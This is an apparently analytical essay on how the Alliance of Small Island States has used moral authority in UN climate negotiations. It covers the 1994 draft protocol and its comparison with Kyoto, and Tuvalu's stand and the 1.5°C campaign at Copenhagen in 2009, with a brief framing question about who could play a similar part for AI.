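# Small island states as the moral voice of climate negotiations, and who could play that part for AI

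## The small island states, the climate talks and the idea of moral authority

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is a negotiating group of 39 small island and low-lying coastal states that has pressed for strict limits on global warming since 1990. Its members lie in the Caribbean, the Pacific, the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, report that together they account for less than 1% of the world's territory, population, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions. They cannot slow warming by cutting their own emissions or threaten states that decline to cut theirs. Yet scholars of the climate talks count AOSIS among the main players. The usual explanation is that larger states feel morally bound to listen to countries that may lose their land to a problem they did little to cause. Whether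 that explanation holds also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of those who want limits on AI have a grievance or a warning but no way to make others act on it.

### The members and how they work together

Rising seas and violent storms endanger all the members, though not equally. The Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu consist entirely of atolls, low rings of coral without high ground, and have reason to fear for their existence as states. Cuba expects serious damage along its coasts but may be able to adapt. Dominica has mountains to retreat to. Belize, Guyana and Suriname are on the American mainland but belong to the group because their coasts are low.

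Their economic interests differ as well. Guyana, Suriname and Papua New Guinea have large tropical forests and want other countries to pay them to leave the trees standing. Singapore, one of the richest societies in the world, runs a very large port and watches any rule on shipping fuel. The small islands are not all poor, and *Many small islands have no room for manoeuvre at COP28* counts only seven of them among the world's least developed countries.

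Despite its reach, AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*). Its members' ambassadors to the UN in New York make the decisions, and the chair country's diplomatic mission does the office work. AOSIS lists Ilana Seid of Palau as chair for 2025 and 2026. The United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS* lists Antigua and Barbuda and Cabo Verde alongside her, so the Pacific, the Caribbean and the remaining oceans are each represented in the alliance's leadership.

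Small island states need the arrangement because many of their delegations consist of one or two people, too few to follow a negotiation that runs in many rooms at once. By pooling staff, they can cover it. They also have to compromise, and the joint position may be some way from what any one member wants.

Betzold and her colleagues tested whether this unity had lasted by counting the written proposals that AOSIS and its members sent to the talks between 1995 and 2011. Up to 2005, most came from the group. From 2006, most members sent at least one of their own, with Belize, Papua New Guinea, Singapore and Tuvalu the most active. Members differed most clearly over forests, but Betzold and her colleagues still judged the alliance cohesive. They relied on public documents, however, and concede that much of the bargaining happens in private.

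### How the climate talks decide

The talks take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments signed in 1992. Its 198 parties meet every year in a conference of the parties, or COP. The first, COP1, took place in Berlin in 1995. Countries negotiate largely through groups, and one country may belong to several. Most members of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) also belong to the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries. Membership gives them more weight, but the bloc also includes Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters. The islands therefore often have to win an argument within the bloc before they can take it to other countries.

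Most environmental treaties allow a vote as a last resort. The climate secretariat drafted such a rule for COP1, draft rule 42, which required a two-thirds majority. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the rule's failure mainly to oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They wanted consensus for every substantive decision and took advice from US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies. A separate dispute over money made agreement harder. Donor countries, above all the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions, which developing countries wanted to put to a vote. The parties never resolved either dispute. They have applied the draft rules of procedure ever since, except rule 42, and so make decisions by consensus by default.

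In ordinary practice, consensus means that no country states an objection before the chair brings down the gavel. How many objections it takes to stop a decision is less certain, and Depledge calls consensus decision-making "an art, not a science". At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, declaring that "one delegation does not have the right to veto". Two years later at Doha, the chair ignored Russia's request for the floor, which Belarus and Ukraine supported. But at Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and they got their way. A country's power alone doesn't explain these outcomes, since Russia was ignored at Doha but was among the countries that prevailed at Katowice.

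Deciding by consensus both helps and hinders the islands. Tuvalu's objection formally counts as much as China's, and a chair would find it much harder to adopt a decision over the objections of 39 states, about a fifth of the parties, than over Bolivia's alone. But governments that want less than the islands do can also object, and over the years a handful of objectors have weakened or postponed many decisions. Under rule 16 of the draft rules, an item that negotiators cannot agree on carries over to the next session. This happened to a text on adaptation in 2026, as the think-tank Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains.

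Besides its technical decisions, a COP may adopt a cover decision, an overarching political text that carries the message most outsiders will hear. At Glasgow in 2021, last-minute objections, mainly from China, India and South Africa, changed the "phaseout" of coal in this text to a "phase down". A committee called the bureau helps to run each conference. The UN's five regional groups held all its seats until the small island states obtained one of their own because of their vulnerability. Oil exporters evidently saw the value of this seat, and promptly asked for a matching one for countries dependent on fossil fuels. They settled for an informal understanding that one of them would always sit on the bureau through a regional group.

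### How the weak might persuade the strong

Structural power is influence that comes from wealth, arms, population or, in climate talks, a large share of emissions, whereas moral authority comes from others accepting that a speaker has a just claim to be heard. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, the lead negotiator for AOSIS, described the gap between the two when she told the reporter Inoke Rabonu that larger states overlook the islands as countries with little to contribute, though she thinks the islands have always had more influence than their size would suggest. Political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen.

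The best-known account of how norms spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and a norm entrepreneur as someone who campaigns to get a new one accepted. Their model case is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. Such campaigners begin by persuasion, giving a practice a new name and meaning. Once enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which governments begin to adopt it without domestic pressure, out of a desire for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty states, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the following twenty years.

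Finnemore and Sikkink add that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states are "critical", meaning that the norm fails in its purpose without them. On land mines the producers were critical, which is why French and British support in 1997 mattered so much. On climate the critical states are the large emitters. AOSIS has about a fifth of the parties and almost none of the emissions, so it cannot bring about the tipping point by itself. But a state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela when it backed the land mine ban, and this is the route open to small islands.

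The islands may not even need to persuade other countries. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union agreed in the 1990s to admit countries from central and eastern Europe although several powerful members expected to lose by it. He attributed the decision to rhetorical entrapment. The members had long declared their union open to European democracies, and supporters of enlargement held them to those declarations until they could not openly refuse without losing credibility. The opponents stopped objecting, though they had not changed their minds. The islands can try the same approach because every party to the 1992 convention promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and would find it awkward to argue that the disappearance of Tuvalu does not count as dangerous.

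Governments can escape the trap by reinterpreting the promise, denying that it applies, or invoking a competing principle such as the right to develop. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, includes a more basic limit stressed by Thomas Risse: rhetorical appeals work only on opponents who share the identity of the community in question. The climate talks include nearly every government on earth, and the bond between them is much weaker than the one between members of the European Union.

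A third approach looks at what the islands do in the negotiations. *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) analyses their influence on the 2009 Copenhagen conference by type of leadership. *Understanding the Power Resources of Small Island States in the UNFCCC* (Gurresø) sets out five types of leadership and applies them to loss and damage, the harm that emissions cuts and adaptation have not prevented.

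- Structural leadership uses material resources. The islands have few, and they make up for it by bargaining through AOSIS and the Group of 77.
- Entrepreneurial leadership consists in drafting deals that others can accept. At Madrid in 2019 island negotiators wrote compromise proposals to break a deadlock between developing and developed countries.
- Intellectual leadership supplies knowledge and ideas. In making their case the islands drew on the UN climate science panel, the IPCC, whose finding that some losses would occur despite every precaution helped to win a separate article on the subject in the Paris Agreement of 2015.
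- Environmental leadership means setting an example at home, as when island states aligned their own emissions plans with a limit of 1.5°C.
- Moral leadership rests on vulnerability without guilt. The islands have repeatedly reminded developed countries of their historical responsibility and described actual losses on their own shores.

Only the last of these is moral authority in the strict sense. An island delegation that wins a point because it brought the best draft wins through skill, and a delegation with no grievance might have done the same.

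### Five conditions and three questions

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions under which a weak speaker might influence strong states. These are hypotheses, and the islands' campaigns since 1990 may contradict any of them.

1. Standing. The speaker suffers first and worst and is hardly to blame. Campaigns against bodily harm to innocent people travel well across cultures, according to research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, especially where the chain from cause to effect is short. The chain from a distant power station to a flooded atoll is long, and an islander who can describe the flood makes it feel shorter.
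2. A simple demand, one that fits a single number or sentence. Clear and specific norms spread more easily than complicated ones, and a government that has accepted a number will find it harder to reinterpret later.
3. A seat whose consent is needed. Consensus supplies this in the climate talks, within the limits that Bolivia discovered.
4. Independent expert backing. A threatened country has an obvious interest in describing the threat as grave, so it helps if scientists who owe it nothing agree.
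5. Strong allies who can afford to agree. Genovese (2020), in *Weak States at Global Climate Negotiations*, goes furthest here, arguing that weak states' influence depends on moral authority that strong states provide. In her account the vulnerability of poor countries enters debates about global justice inside rich ones, and this pushes the leaders of rich countries to concede.

Early explanations of AOSIS's success include unity and skilled leadership. The list leaves these out because they help any coalition, whether or not it has a moral claim.

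We can measure the islands' influence by asking whether the text moved towards their demand, whether it would have moved without them, and whether states then changed their conduct. Answering the first question takes little more than comparing drafts. The second is much harder because it is hypothetical, and the best available evidence is usually who else wanted the same outcome, how early they wanted it, and what negotiators later admitted. On the third, a norm can exist well before behaviour changes. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which felt obliged to explain why it kept using land mines in Korea. That showed a norm had taken hold, even though the mines stayed in place.

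### The realist objection

Realists, who hold that states act on interest and power, would reply that words without power have no effect on bargains that governments strike for other reasons. A large state that already favours a tighter limit will gladly let an islander ask for it, while one that does not will applaud the speech and still vote its interest or, under consensus, withhold its consent. Genovese's argument can also support the realist view, because if strong states provide the moral authority of weak ones, they can presumably withdraw it.

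The objection is serious but can be overstated. E. H. Carr, often read as the great debunker of idealism, wrote that "Political action must be based on a coordination of morality and power". More recently, Petrova examined the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed, and found that the new norms spread quickly, in part because of that opposition. Climate is a less favourable case. A country that gives up land mines protects its own land whatever the United States does, whereas an emissions agreement that the largest emitters ignore will not protect Kiribati from the rising sea. Perhaps for this reason, Sikkink (2024), in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, sees most promise in campaigns against fossil fuel companies and the government policies that support them, such as subsidies.

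The two views lead to different expectations. If the realists are right, the islands should win where powerful states already leaned their way, those states should give up little of value, and little should change afterwards. Showing that moral authority had an effect of its own would require at least one case in which a powerful government gave up something it valued and would have kept if the islands had stayed silent.

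## The islands' draft treaty of 1994 and the Kyoto Protocol

The small island states made a moral argument about the climate before they formed a negotiating group. In November 1989, delegates from fourteen of them met in Malé, the capital of the Maldives, for a conference on sea-level rise. Jack Hopa, a minister from Vanuatu, told them that scientists agreed on the danger of warming (Tagai, 2019, *When small island nations speak, we should listen*). The delegates adopted the Malé Declaration, in which they wrote that the world's nations "now have a moral obligation" to stabilise and then reduce greenhouse gases (quoted in *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands' Regional Politics and Cooperation*, E-International Relations). They expected warming of 1 to 2°C by 2030 and asked richer countries for technology, money and training. Twenty years later, Goering (2009) remarked in a report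 for Reuters AlertNet that a summit could have passed the same text that week.

The Maldives sent the declaration to the UN two days after the conference closed, and AOSIS (2024) still dates its members' collective warnings from it. The alliance formed in 1990, around the time of the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. The Maldives, Vanuatu, and Trinidad and Tobago took the lead, and 24 states joined at the start. At Geneva they joined the Group of 77 in demanding immediate action, according to the fact sheet *Climate change small island states and their coastal areas*. Robert Van Lierop, Vanuatu's UN ambassador, became the first chair. Few members had lawyers to spare for a treaty negotiation, so the alliance relied on the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), a London group of lawyers, for legal advice and drafting help.

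### What the islands obtained in 1992

Governments negotiated the climate convention between early 1991 and May 1992. In June 1991 Vanuatu submitted a list of elements for the treaty on behalf of AOSIS, and later that year it proposed an insurance scheme for damage from rising seas, which other governments rejected. In their first-hand account of the talks, *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian (1999) report that the alliance achieved ten of the twelve goals it had set itself. They call the convention "a singular triumph" for a group that larger states had until then kept on the sidelines.

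The score calls for some caution because Van Lierop had led the alliance and was in effect assessing his own work. It also gives every goal the same weight, and the convention set no specific targets or timetables for industrialised countries to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, an omission that Ashe and his co-authors themselves regret. They add that the financial arrangements were neither permanent nor clear, especially for adaptation, and that the convention made no specific provision for managing threatened coasts.

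The islands did secure recognition. The preamble describes low-lying and other small island countries as particularly vulnerable, and they come first in Article 4.8's list of countries whose needs the parties must consider. Countries that depend on producing and exporting fossil fuels appear further down the list, so the oil exporters also obtained recognition, for the harm that climate policy might do to them.

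The islands gained their seat on the bureau through the draft rules of procedure. Betzold and colleagues consider this seat the alliance's most prominent gain. AOSIS later won reserved seats on other bodies, including the boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund, though only after hard bargaining. A seat gives a small delegation early knowledge of what others are planning and some say over procedure. Large emitters can also concede one fairly easily, since it does not oblige anyone to burn less coal.

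### The draft protocol

The convention allowed for later treaties, called protocols, which could contain the missing targets. It required the secretariat to send any proposed protocol to all parties at least six months before the session that would adopt it. COP1 was due to open in Berlin on 28 March 1995. Annette des Iles of Trinidad and Tobago, who had succeeded Van Lierop as chair, submitted a complete draft of twenty articles on 20 September 1994, about a week before the deadline. The secretariat circulated it the next day.

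The draft's central demand was that each developed country in Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised parties, cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20% from the 1990 level by 2005 (Article 3, as reproduced in UNFCCC's *Review of the Adequacy of Commitments in Article 4*, 1994). Targets for methane and other gases would follow at the first meeting of the protocol's parties. Governments would review all the targets within five years of the protocol's entry into force. Developing countries would take on no new duties, though any of them could volunteer to do so.

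Other clauses would have made the treaty harder to block. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could have amended it, whereas the convention required three-quarters. Any thirty ratifications would have brought it into force. This would have prevented a veto by a large emitter, but thirty states with nothing to cut could have brought the treaty into force among themselves, and no country would have had to reduce its emissions until it joined.

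des Iles (1995), in *AOSIS presents a draft protocol to the UNFCCC on GHG emissions reductions*, explained the text to negotiators in New York on 8 February 1995. She began with survival, saying that for many small islands the negotiations concerned their very existence. Most of what followed was legal explanation, article by article. She stressed several times that AOSIS did not want to disturb the bargain of 1992. The convention already obliged developed countries to take the lead, and the draft turned that promise into a number, which is the logic of rhetorical entrapment.

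The islands took the number from a conference on the atmosphere in Toronto in June 1988, which had proposed a 20% cut from 1988 levels by 2005 as a first global goal. Des Iles said openly that AOSIS had chosen the "Toronto Target" because it already had considerable political support. She also recalled the conference's estimate that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would take cuts of more than 50%. The islands' opening proposal was therefore well under half of the estimated requirement, despite their reputation for asking too much.

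Germany presented its own elements for a protocol at the same session (*INC-11 Highlights*, 1995). Several other developed countries had already pledged to reduce their emissions. Des Iles welcomed those pledges and offered the islands' protocol as a way to make them binding on all of Annex I.

### From Berlin to Kyoto

AOSIS (1995) wanted the parties to adopt the draft at Berlin. The parties instead agreed that the commitments of 1992 were inadequate and set up a new negotiation, under the Berlin Mandate, to strengthen them by 1997. The mandate called for numerical limits and reductions by dates "such as 2005, 2010 and 2020", and it ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

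China, India and Brazil supported AOSIS in calling for targets and timetables, although the oil exporters in the Group of 77 opposed them. It was easy for the three countries to agree, because neither the islands' draft nor the mandate imposed new obligations on them. Their support still mattered, because it meant that industrialised countries could not present the demand as a concern of small islands alone.

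The industrialised powers did the serious bargaining over numbers among themselves. In 1997 the European Union proposed a 15% cut by 2010, Japan suggested a basic rate of 5%, and the United States offered only to return to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. At Kyoto that December, the chairman's working text, UNFCCC's *Non-paper by the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1997), still cited the Berlin Mandate in its preamble. But the mandate contained no percentages, and the conference never really negotiated the national targets as a whole. In the final hours, developed countries wrote down their figures and handed them to the secretariat without further multilateral discussion.

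| | Islands' draft, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of cut | At least 20% for each country | At least 5% for the group; national targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Union to a 10% increase for Iceland |
| Baseline | 1990 | 1990 for most countries |
| Date | 2005 | Average of 2008 to 2012 |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide, with others to follow | Six gases counted together |
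| Countries bound | Annex I countries that joined, from a list of about 35 | 38 industrialised countries and the European Community, if they ratified |
| Entry into force | 30 ratifications | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide |

Kyoto's headline target was a quarter of the cut the islands had asked for, and it was due at least three years later. The comparison is not exact, because Kyoto covered more gases and the draft applied its percentage to each country separately. The real cut was probably smaller than the figures suggest. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and their emissions had already fallen far below those levels as Soviet industry collapsed. Kyoto also introduced emissions trading, so other countries could buy their unused allowances instead of reducing their own emissions.

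Fiji and Antigua and Barbuda were the first countries to ratify, in 1998. Their ratifications counted towards the 55 countries required for the protocol to take effect, but not towards the required 55% of emissions. After the United States declined to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, the year by which the islands had wanted the 20% cut completed. Later that year, a draft United Nations resolution recorded 156 ratifications, with industrialised members accounting for 61.6% of emissions.

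### Borrowed power

Carola Betzold's *"Borrowing" Power to Influence International Negotiations* (2010) studied the talks from 1990 to 1997 to explain how the alliance had got even this far. She took up a puzzle in bargaining theory: parties with few resources sometimes do better against strong ones than their resources would predict. The negotiation scholars Jeffrey Rubin and William Zartman had suggested that a weak party can borrow power from outside sources. Floriánová (2019), in *Against all odds*, describes the four sources Betzold distinguished, each of which has a counterpart in the islands' campaign.

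A weak state can gain influence through the negotiating process by forming a coalition, learning the rules and moving before others do, as AOSIS did when it met the six-month deadline with a finished text. UN talks suit this approach because they are more inclusive and transparent than talks between two governments (*Low Power Pacific Contributions to Multilateral Diplomacy*, 2005). A weak state can also draw influence from norms that other states already accept. The islands could appeal to their vulnerability and to the promise of 1992.

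Betzold's two remaining sources of power are the party a weak state is trying to persuade and third parties such as non-governmental organisations, experts and the press. The state can borrow from the first by showing that its proposal serves that party's own interest. The islands tried this when they argued that climate change would harm every country and that they merely faced it first. The London lawyers were third parties, and the scientists who had met at Toronto arguably were too.

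In their later summary of the study, Betzold and colleagues report that AOSIS succeeded by stressing common interests, raising moral concerns and "playing by the rules". They also credit thorough preparation and moving first. The appeal to norms draws directly on moral authority, and the other kinds of borrowing may depend on it. FIELD's lawyers, for example, might have been less willing to work for a coalition of coal exporters.

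The scheme explains AOSIS's behavior better than it explains the results. AOSIS could draw on all four kinds of borrowed power both in 1995, when it helped secure a mandate for binding targets, and in 1997, when it had little visible effect on the percentages. Something else must explain the difference, most likely that governments faced a greater burden at Kyoto, where they had to specify how much they would cut emissions, than at Berlin, where they only had to agree to negotiate.

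The most enthusiastic judgements of the alliance's influence also concern the period before that test. The account by Ashe and colleagues ends in June 1992. Davis, whom Betzold and colleagues quote, found a "profound and continuing impact on global climate policy" in 1996, a year before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted. Betzold warned against judging influence by outcomes alone, since a weak state may gain something by getting others to treat it as a serious participant. That is reasonable, and AOSIS did become one, but such recognition is valuable to islands threatened by rising seas mainly as a means to lower emissions.

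### Whether the draft moved the outcome

Kyoto resembles the islands' draft in two important ways. It set binding national targets, most of them measured against 1990 levels, and applied them only to industrialised countries. Other similarities are little evidence that the draft influenced Kyoto. Both texts forbid reservations, for instance, but des Iles had told negotiators that AOSIS took such clauses from the convention.

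Even the important similarities between the AOSIS draft and the Kyoto Protocol had other origins. The convention already used 1990 as its reference year and required the parties to review their commitments at the first COP, in Berlin, so they would have debated targets there without any island proposal. China and India would still have resisted new duties for developing countries, and Germany also wanted a protocol. AOSIS added a complete text that the parties could lawfully have adopted in Berlin. Governments that disliked it had to offer an alternative, which probably made it harder for them to leave without committing to negotiate.

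The islands' influence is much harder to find in the emissions targets. The final cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan all lie between the American and European proposals of 1997. The islands' proposal of 20% may have helped make the European one look moderate. But the European Union had its own reasons to propose a large cut, because Britain's move from coal to gas and the closure of East German industry had already lowered its emissions.

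Of the powerful governments, the United States came closest to giving something up, since it had offered no cut below 1990 levels and accepted one of 7%. It also obtained emissions trading and credit for forests in the same deal. In July 1997, the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound industrialised countries but set no limits for developing ones. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001, so it never bound the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

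## Copenhagen 2009: the campaign for 1.5°C fails

The Kyoto Protocol's targets covered only the years 2008 to 2012, and governments gave themselves until COP15, at Copenhagen in December 2009, to agree on what would follow. AOSIS went there asking for a limit on warming itself, of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. This limit had almost no support among the large emitters, whereas the figure AOSIS chose in 1994 already had political support.

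### Why 2°C, and why the islands wanted less

Most governments that had named a limit had settled on 2°C. The economist William Nordhaus had suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C as a goal in 1996. In July 2009 the leaders of the Major Economies Forum, a group of the largest emitters, endorsed it too. At a press conference on 10 July, Dessima Williams, Grenada's ambassador to the UN and chair of AOSIS, welcomed the leaders' statements but said the alliance still wanted warming kept below 1.5°C (United Nations' *Press Conference by Alliance of Small Island States on Climate Change* (2009)).

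The 2°C figure was a judgement about how much damage the world could tolerate, and an atoll can tolerate less than a continent. The islands also argued that the science behind it was outdated. In 2007 the IPCC had projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. In slides on the UNFCCC website, AOSIS compared this with newer projections of 50 to 140 cm and pointed out that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking about three times as fast as the IPCC had projected.

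This was good evidence that 2°C would be dangerous. There was less evidence that the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C, and the slides described only pathways "below 2ºC" as feasible. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), a detailed record of the talks, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told delegates on the opening day at Copenhagen that emissions had to peak by 2015 to hold warming to between 2.0 and 2.4°C. The islands wanted the same peak year for 1.5°C, so emissions would have had to fall faster after 2015.

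Leaders of small island states met in New York on 21 September and called for warming to be limited to "well below 1.5° C" and greenhouse gases to be stabilised at well below 350 parts per million, in AOSIS's *Declaration on Climate Change 2009* (2009). They wanted developed countries to cut their emissions by more than 45% from 1990 levels by 2020. Fiji Sun's *Pacific Leaders Plead for Climate Change Action* (2009) reported from the summit that existing pledges came to between 11 and 18%, which put the world on course for 3°C or more. Carbon dioxide alone was already at 387 parts per million, so meeting the islands' target meant reducing the amount of greenhouse gas already in the atmosphere.

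They also asked developing countries to make "a significant deviation from business as usual", with finance and technology from abroad. The 1994 draft had carefully avoided asking anything of these countries. A limit of 1.5°C would leave China and India, which had backed the islands in Berlin, much less room to increase their emissions.

### "1.5 to stay alive"

AOSIS launched its slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", in 2009. Williams presented it as the group's mantra at a seminar for negotiators from vulnerable countries on 10 September, according to a press release in the Solomon Times (2009). President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives used it at the New York summit on 21 September. He asked whether leaders should let their people become "climate change guinea pigs", and listed the flooding, coral bleaching and salty drinking water they already faced at 0.8°C of warming. By December the campaign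 had a Caribbean song, badges, T-shirts and stickers, and the Caribbean Community used the slogan as the theme of an event at Copenhagen (DFID's *Hot from the '1.5 to survive' camp at COP15* (2009)).

The islands' most useful allies were the least developed countries, many of them African. On 14 August the two groups jointly demanded that warming be kept as far below 1.5°C as possible. AirClim's *Island states demand 95 per cent emission cuts* reports that together they had 80 members and about 800 million people. A summit of vulnerable countries made a similar demand in November (Mongabay, *Nations vulnerable to global warming present demands*, 2009). African speakers linked the limit to harms other than sea level rise. Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, who chaired the least developed countries, said that 2°C would leave millions of people suffering from hunger, disease, floods and water shortages.

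By mid-December more than 100 countries had taken up the call for 1.5°C, according to a 2015 opinion article in Common Dreams. That was over half the parties to the convention, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. The norm still didn't spread by itself, probably because none of the critical states, the large emitters, supported it. Countries that emitted little also had little to give up by supporting it, and the Copenhagen talks would test how long they would hold out for it.

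### Tuvalu halts the talks

Since the 2007 Bali conference, governments had negotiated on two tracks, one on new Kyoto targets for industrialised countries other than the United States, and the other on American commitments and voluntary action by developing countries. Tuvalu wanted each track to end in a binding treaty, and it had submitted a draft protocol by the six-month deadline, as AOSIS had done in 1994.

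Tuvalu presented the draft on 9 December, the third day, and asked for a contact group, an open working group in which all parties could negotiate the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 December 2009* (2009) lists AOSIS, Costa Rica, Senegal and Kenya among the supporters. Saudi Arabia, China, India, Venezuela, Nigeria and several others objected. Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister presiding over the conference, had proposed the group, but said that without consensus she could only consult informally. Tuvalu then proposed suspending the conference until the matter was settled, and the session stopped.

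The objectors had reasons beyond defending oil. Kyoto exempted developing countries, and Chee reported from Copenhagen the next day that many of them feared a second treaty would merge the two tracks. Tuvalu insisted that its protocol would complement Kyoto, but even its admirers were uneasy about this. In *A bold move in dark times* (2009), Climate Action Network described roars of applause for Tuvalu in the hallways, then reminded parties that they must stand behind Kyoto.

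Chris Davies, a British member of the European Parliament who attended the talks, wrote that the threat to Tuvalu gave it "huge moral authority" and that he was glad to see one strong objection make a difference. But he added that countries opposed to an ambitious treaty could object just as easily (Davies 2009). Such countries had already done so when they blocked Tuvalu's contact group.

On 10 December Tuvalu tried again in the parallel meeting of the Kyoto Protocol's parties, where it had proposed amendments to the protocol. It had a legal advantage in this meeting because the protocol allowed a three-quarters majority to adopt an amendment if consensus failed, and Tuvalu pointed this out. China expressed sympathy but opposed discussing amendments that in its view did not strengthen the protocol. Nobody put the question to a vote, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10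 December 2009* (2009) says the meeting again ended without agreement on how to proceed.

Two days later Ian Fry, Tuvalu's chief negotiator, made the best-known speech of the conference. He reminded delegates that Tuvalu's whole population lived less than two metres above the sea, and said it was ironic that "some senators in the U.S. Congress" were deciding the fate of the world. President Obama had just collected the Nobel Peace Prize, and Fry suggested that he honour it by dealing with climate change. Fry said he had woken up crying that morning, and ended, "The fate of my country rests in your hands" (Grist's *Tuvalu to Obama and the Senate* (2009)). Van Ypersele recalled that Fry's voice was breaking (*Maldives president addresses COP15; Tuvalu; Solomons* (2009)).

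Fry asked that ministers at least have the option of signing a binding treaty at Copenhagen. Hedegaard replied that "no option will be taken off the table". Jonathan Pershing of the United States spoke a few minutes later and did not directly respond. The same morning Papua New Guinea, a member of AOSIS, made clear that it did not support the alliance's proposal (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2009* (2009)). The contact group never met. On the last day the chair announced that the proposed protocols would move to the next year's agenda.

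### The leaders' bargain

About 115 heads of state and government arrived in the second week, and the negotiations moved out of the open meetings. On the evening of 16 December, Tuvalu complained that nobody had yet consulted it about how the talks would continue. By then the working texts were full of brackets marking disagreements, and many delegations accepted that leaders would have to settle the main issues in a smaller group.

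Accounts differ over who made the deal. Grenada later listed its own prime minister and the Maldives among the participants, along with the United States, China, India, Brazil and several European countries. The Maldives President's Office wrote that 25 leaders had "thrashed out" a text. But World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) credits the document to a small group including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and notes that none of the countries involved had a Kyoto target. Most likely, the larger group worked on a draft and the large emitters settled what they could accept. Two island leaders were therefore close to the bargaining but had no evident way to stop the others from making a deal without them.

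The result was the Copenhagen Accord, which was about three pages long and based on neither of the negotiating texts. Its signatories would aim to keep warming below 2°C. Developed countries would choose their own emissions targets for 2020, and large developing countries would list the actions they planned. China and other major developing economies had never before made explicit pledges of this kind, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*. None of the pledges was binding. Rich countries promised nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The accord's last paragraph called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider strengthening the long-term goal, including "in relation to temperature rises of 1.5°C".

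Obama announced the accord and left for Washington before most delegations had seen it. The closing session opened at three in the morning on Saturday 19 December. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, who had taken over as conference president, gave parties an hour to read the accord and decide.

Fry, speaking early, said that the UN respected nations large and small, and that it was disrespectful to announce a deal before the conference had considered it. He argued that the text lacked a scientific basis and included no insurance scheme for climate damage. He said of the money that "it looks like we are being offered" thirty pieces of silver to betray his people (RNZ). He said Tuvalu could not accept the document. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also attacked it.

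The Maldives supported the accord. Its delegate regretted the absence of a 1.5°C limit, but thought the deal could lead to a binding treaty in 2010, and later begged other developing countries to "keep the document alive". Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, said that it stood by the document and the process. So did Lesotho for the least developed countries and Algeria for the African Group, whose members had made up most of the campaign's supporters outside the islands. The coalition of more than 100 countries that had called for 1.5°C largely accepted 2°C within hours of seeing the deal.

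Rasmussen concluded that the rules did not allow him to adopt the accord over the objections. After further talks on the conference floor, the parties agreed at about half past ten only to "take note" of it, which recorded its existence without approving it. Countries could then add their names, and 141 eventually did. Tuvalu and the other objectors had denied the accord formal status, but they could not stop the large emitters from going ahead with it or make them agree to anything stronger.

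### How much the islands had won

Águeda Corneloup and Mol judged the outcome more favourably, concluding that the islands secured "a surprisingly large part" of their agenda. They compared the process and the final accord with the islands' three core demands, which were a 1.5°C limit, money for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. They also examined the islands' strategies in the run-up to Copenhagen, looking at leadership and at discourse, meaning the terms in which people understand and argue about an issue. They found that the islands used entrepreneurial, intellectual and environmental leadership, and made particular use of moral claims.

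The islands showed each kind of leadership. Tuvalu drafted a treaty, and AOSIS brought recent science into the debate. Nasheed, whose cabinet had held a meeting underwater in October, promised to make the Maldives carbon-neutral within ten years. But Corneloup and Mol attribute the islands' success especially to coalitions with other states and with non-state groups, including looser "discourse coalitions" of people who argue in the same terms without necessarily planning together. A slogan short enough to fit on a badge is well suited to building a discourse coalition, because it lets a campaigner in London and a minister in Lesotho make the same demand.

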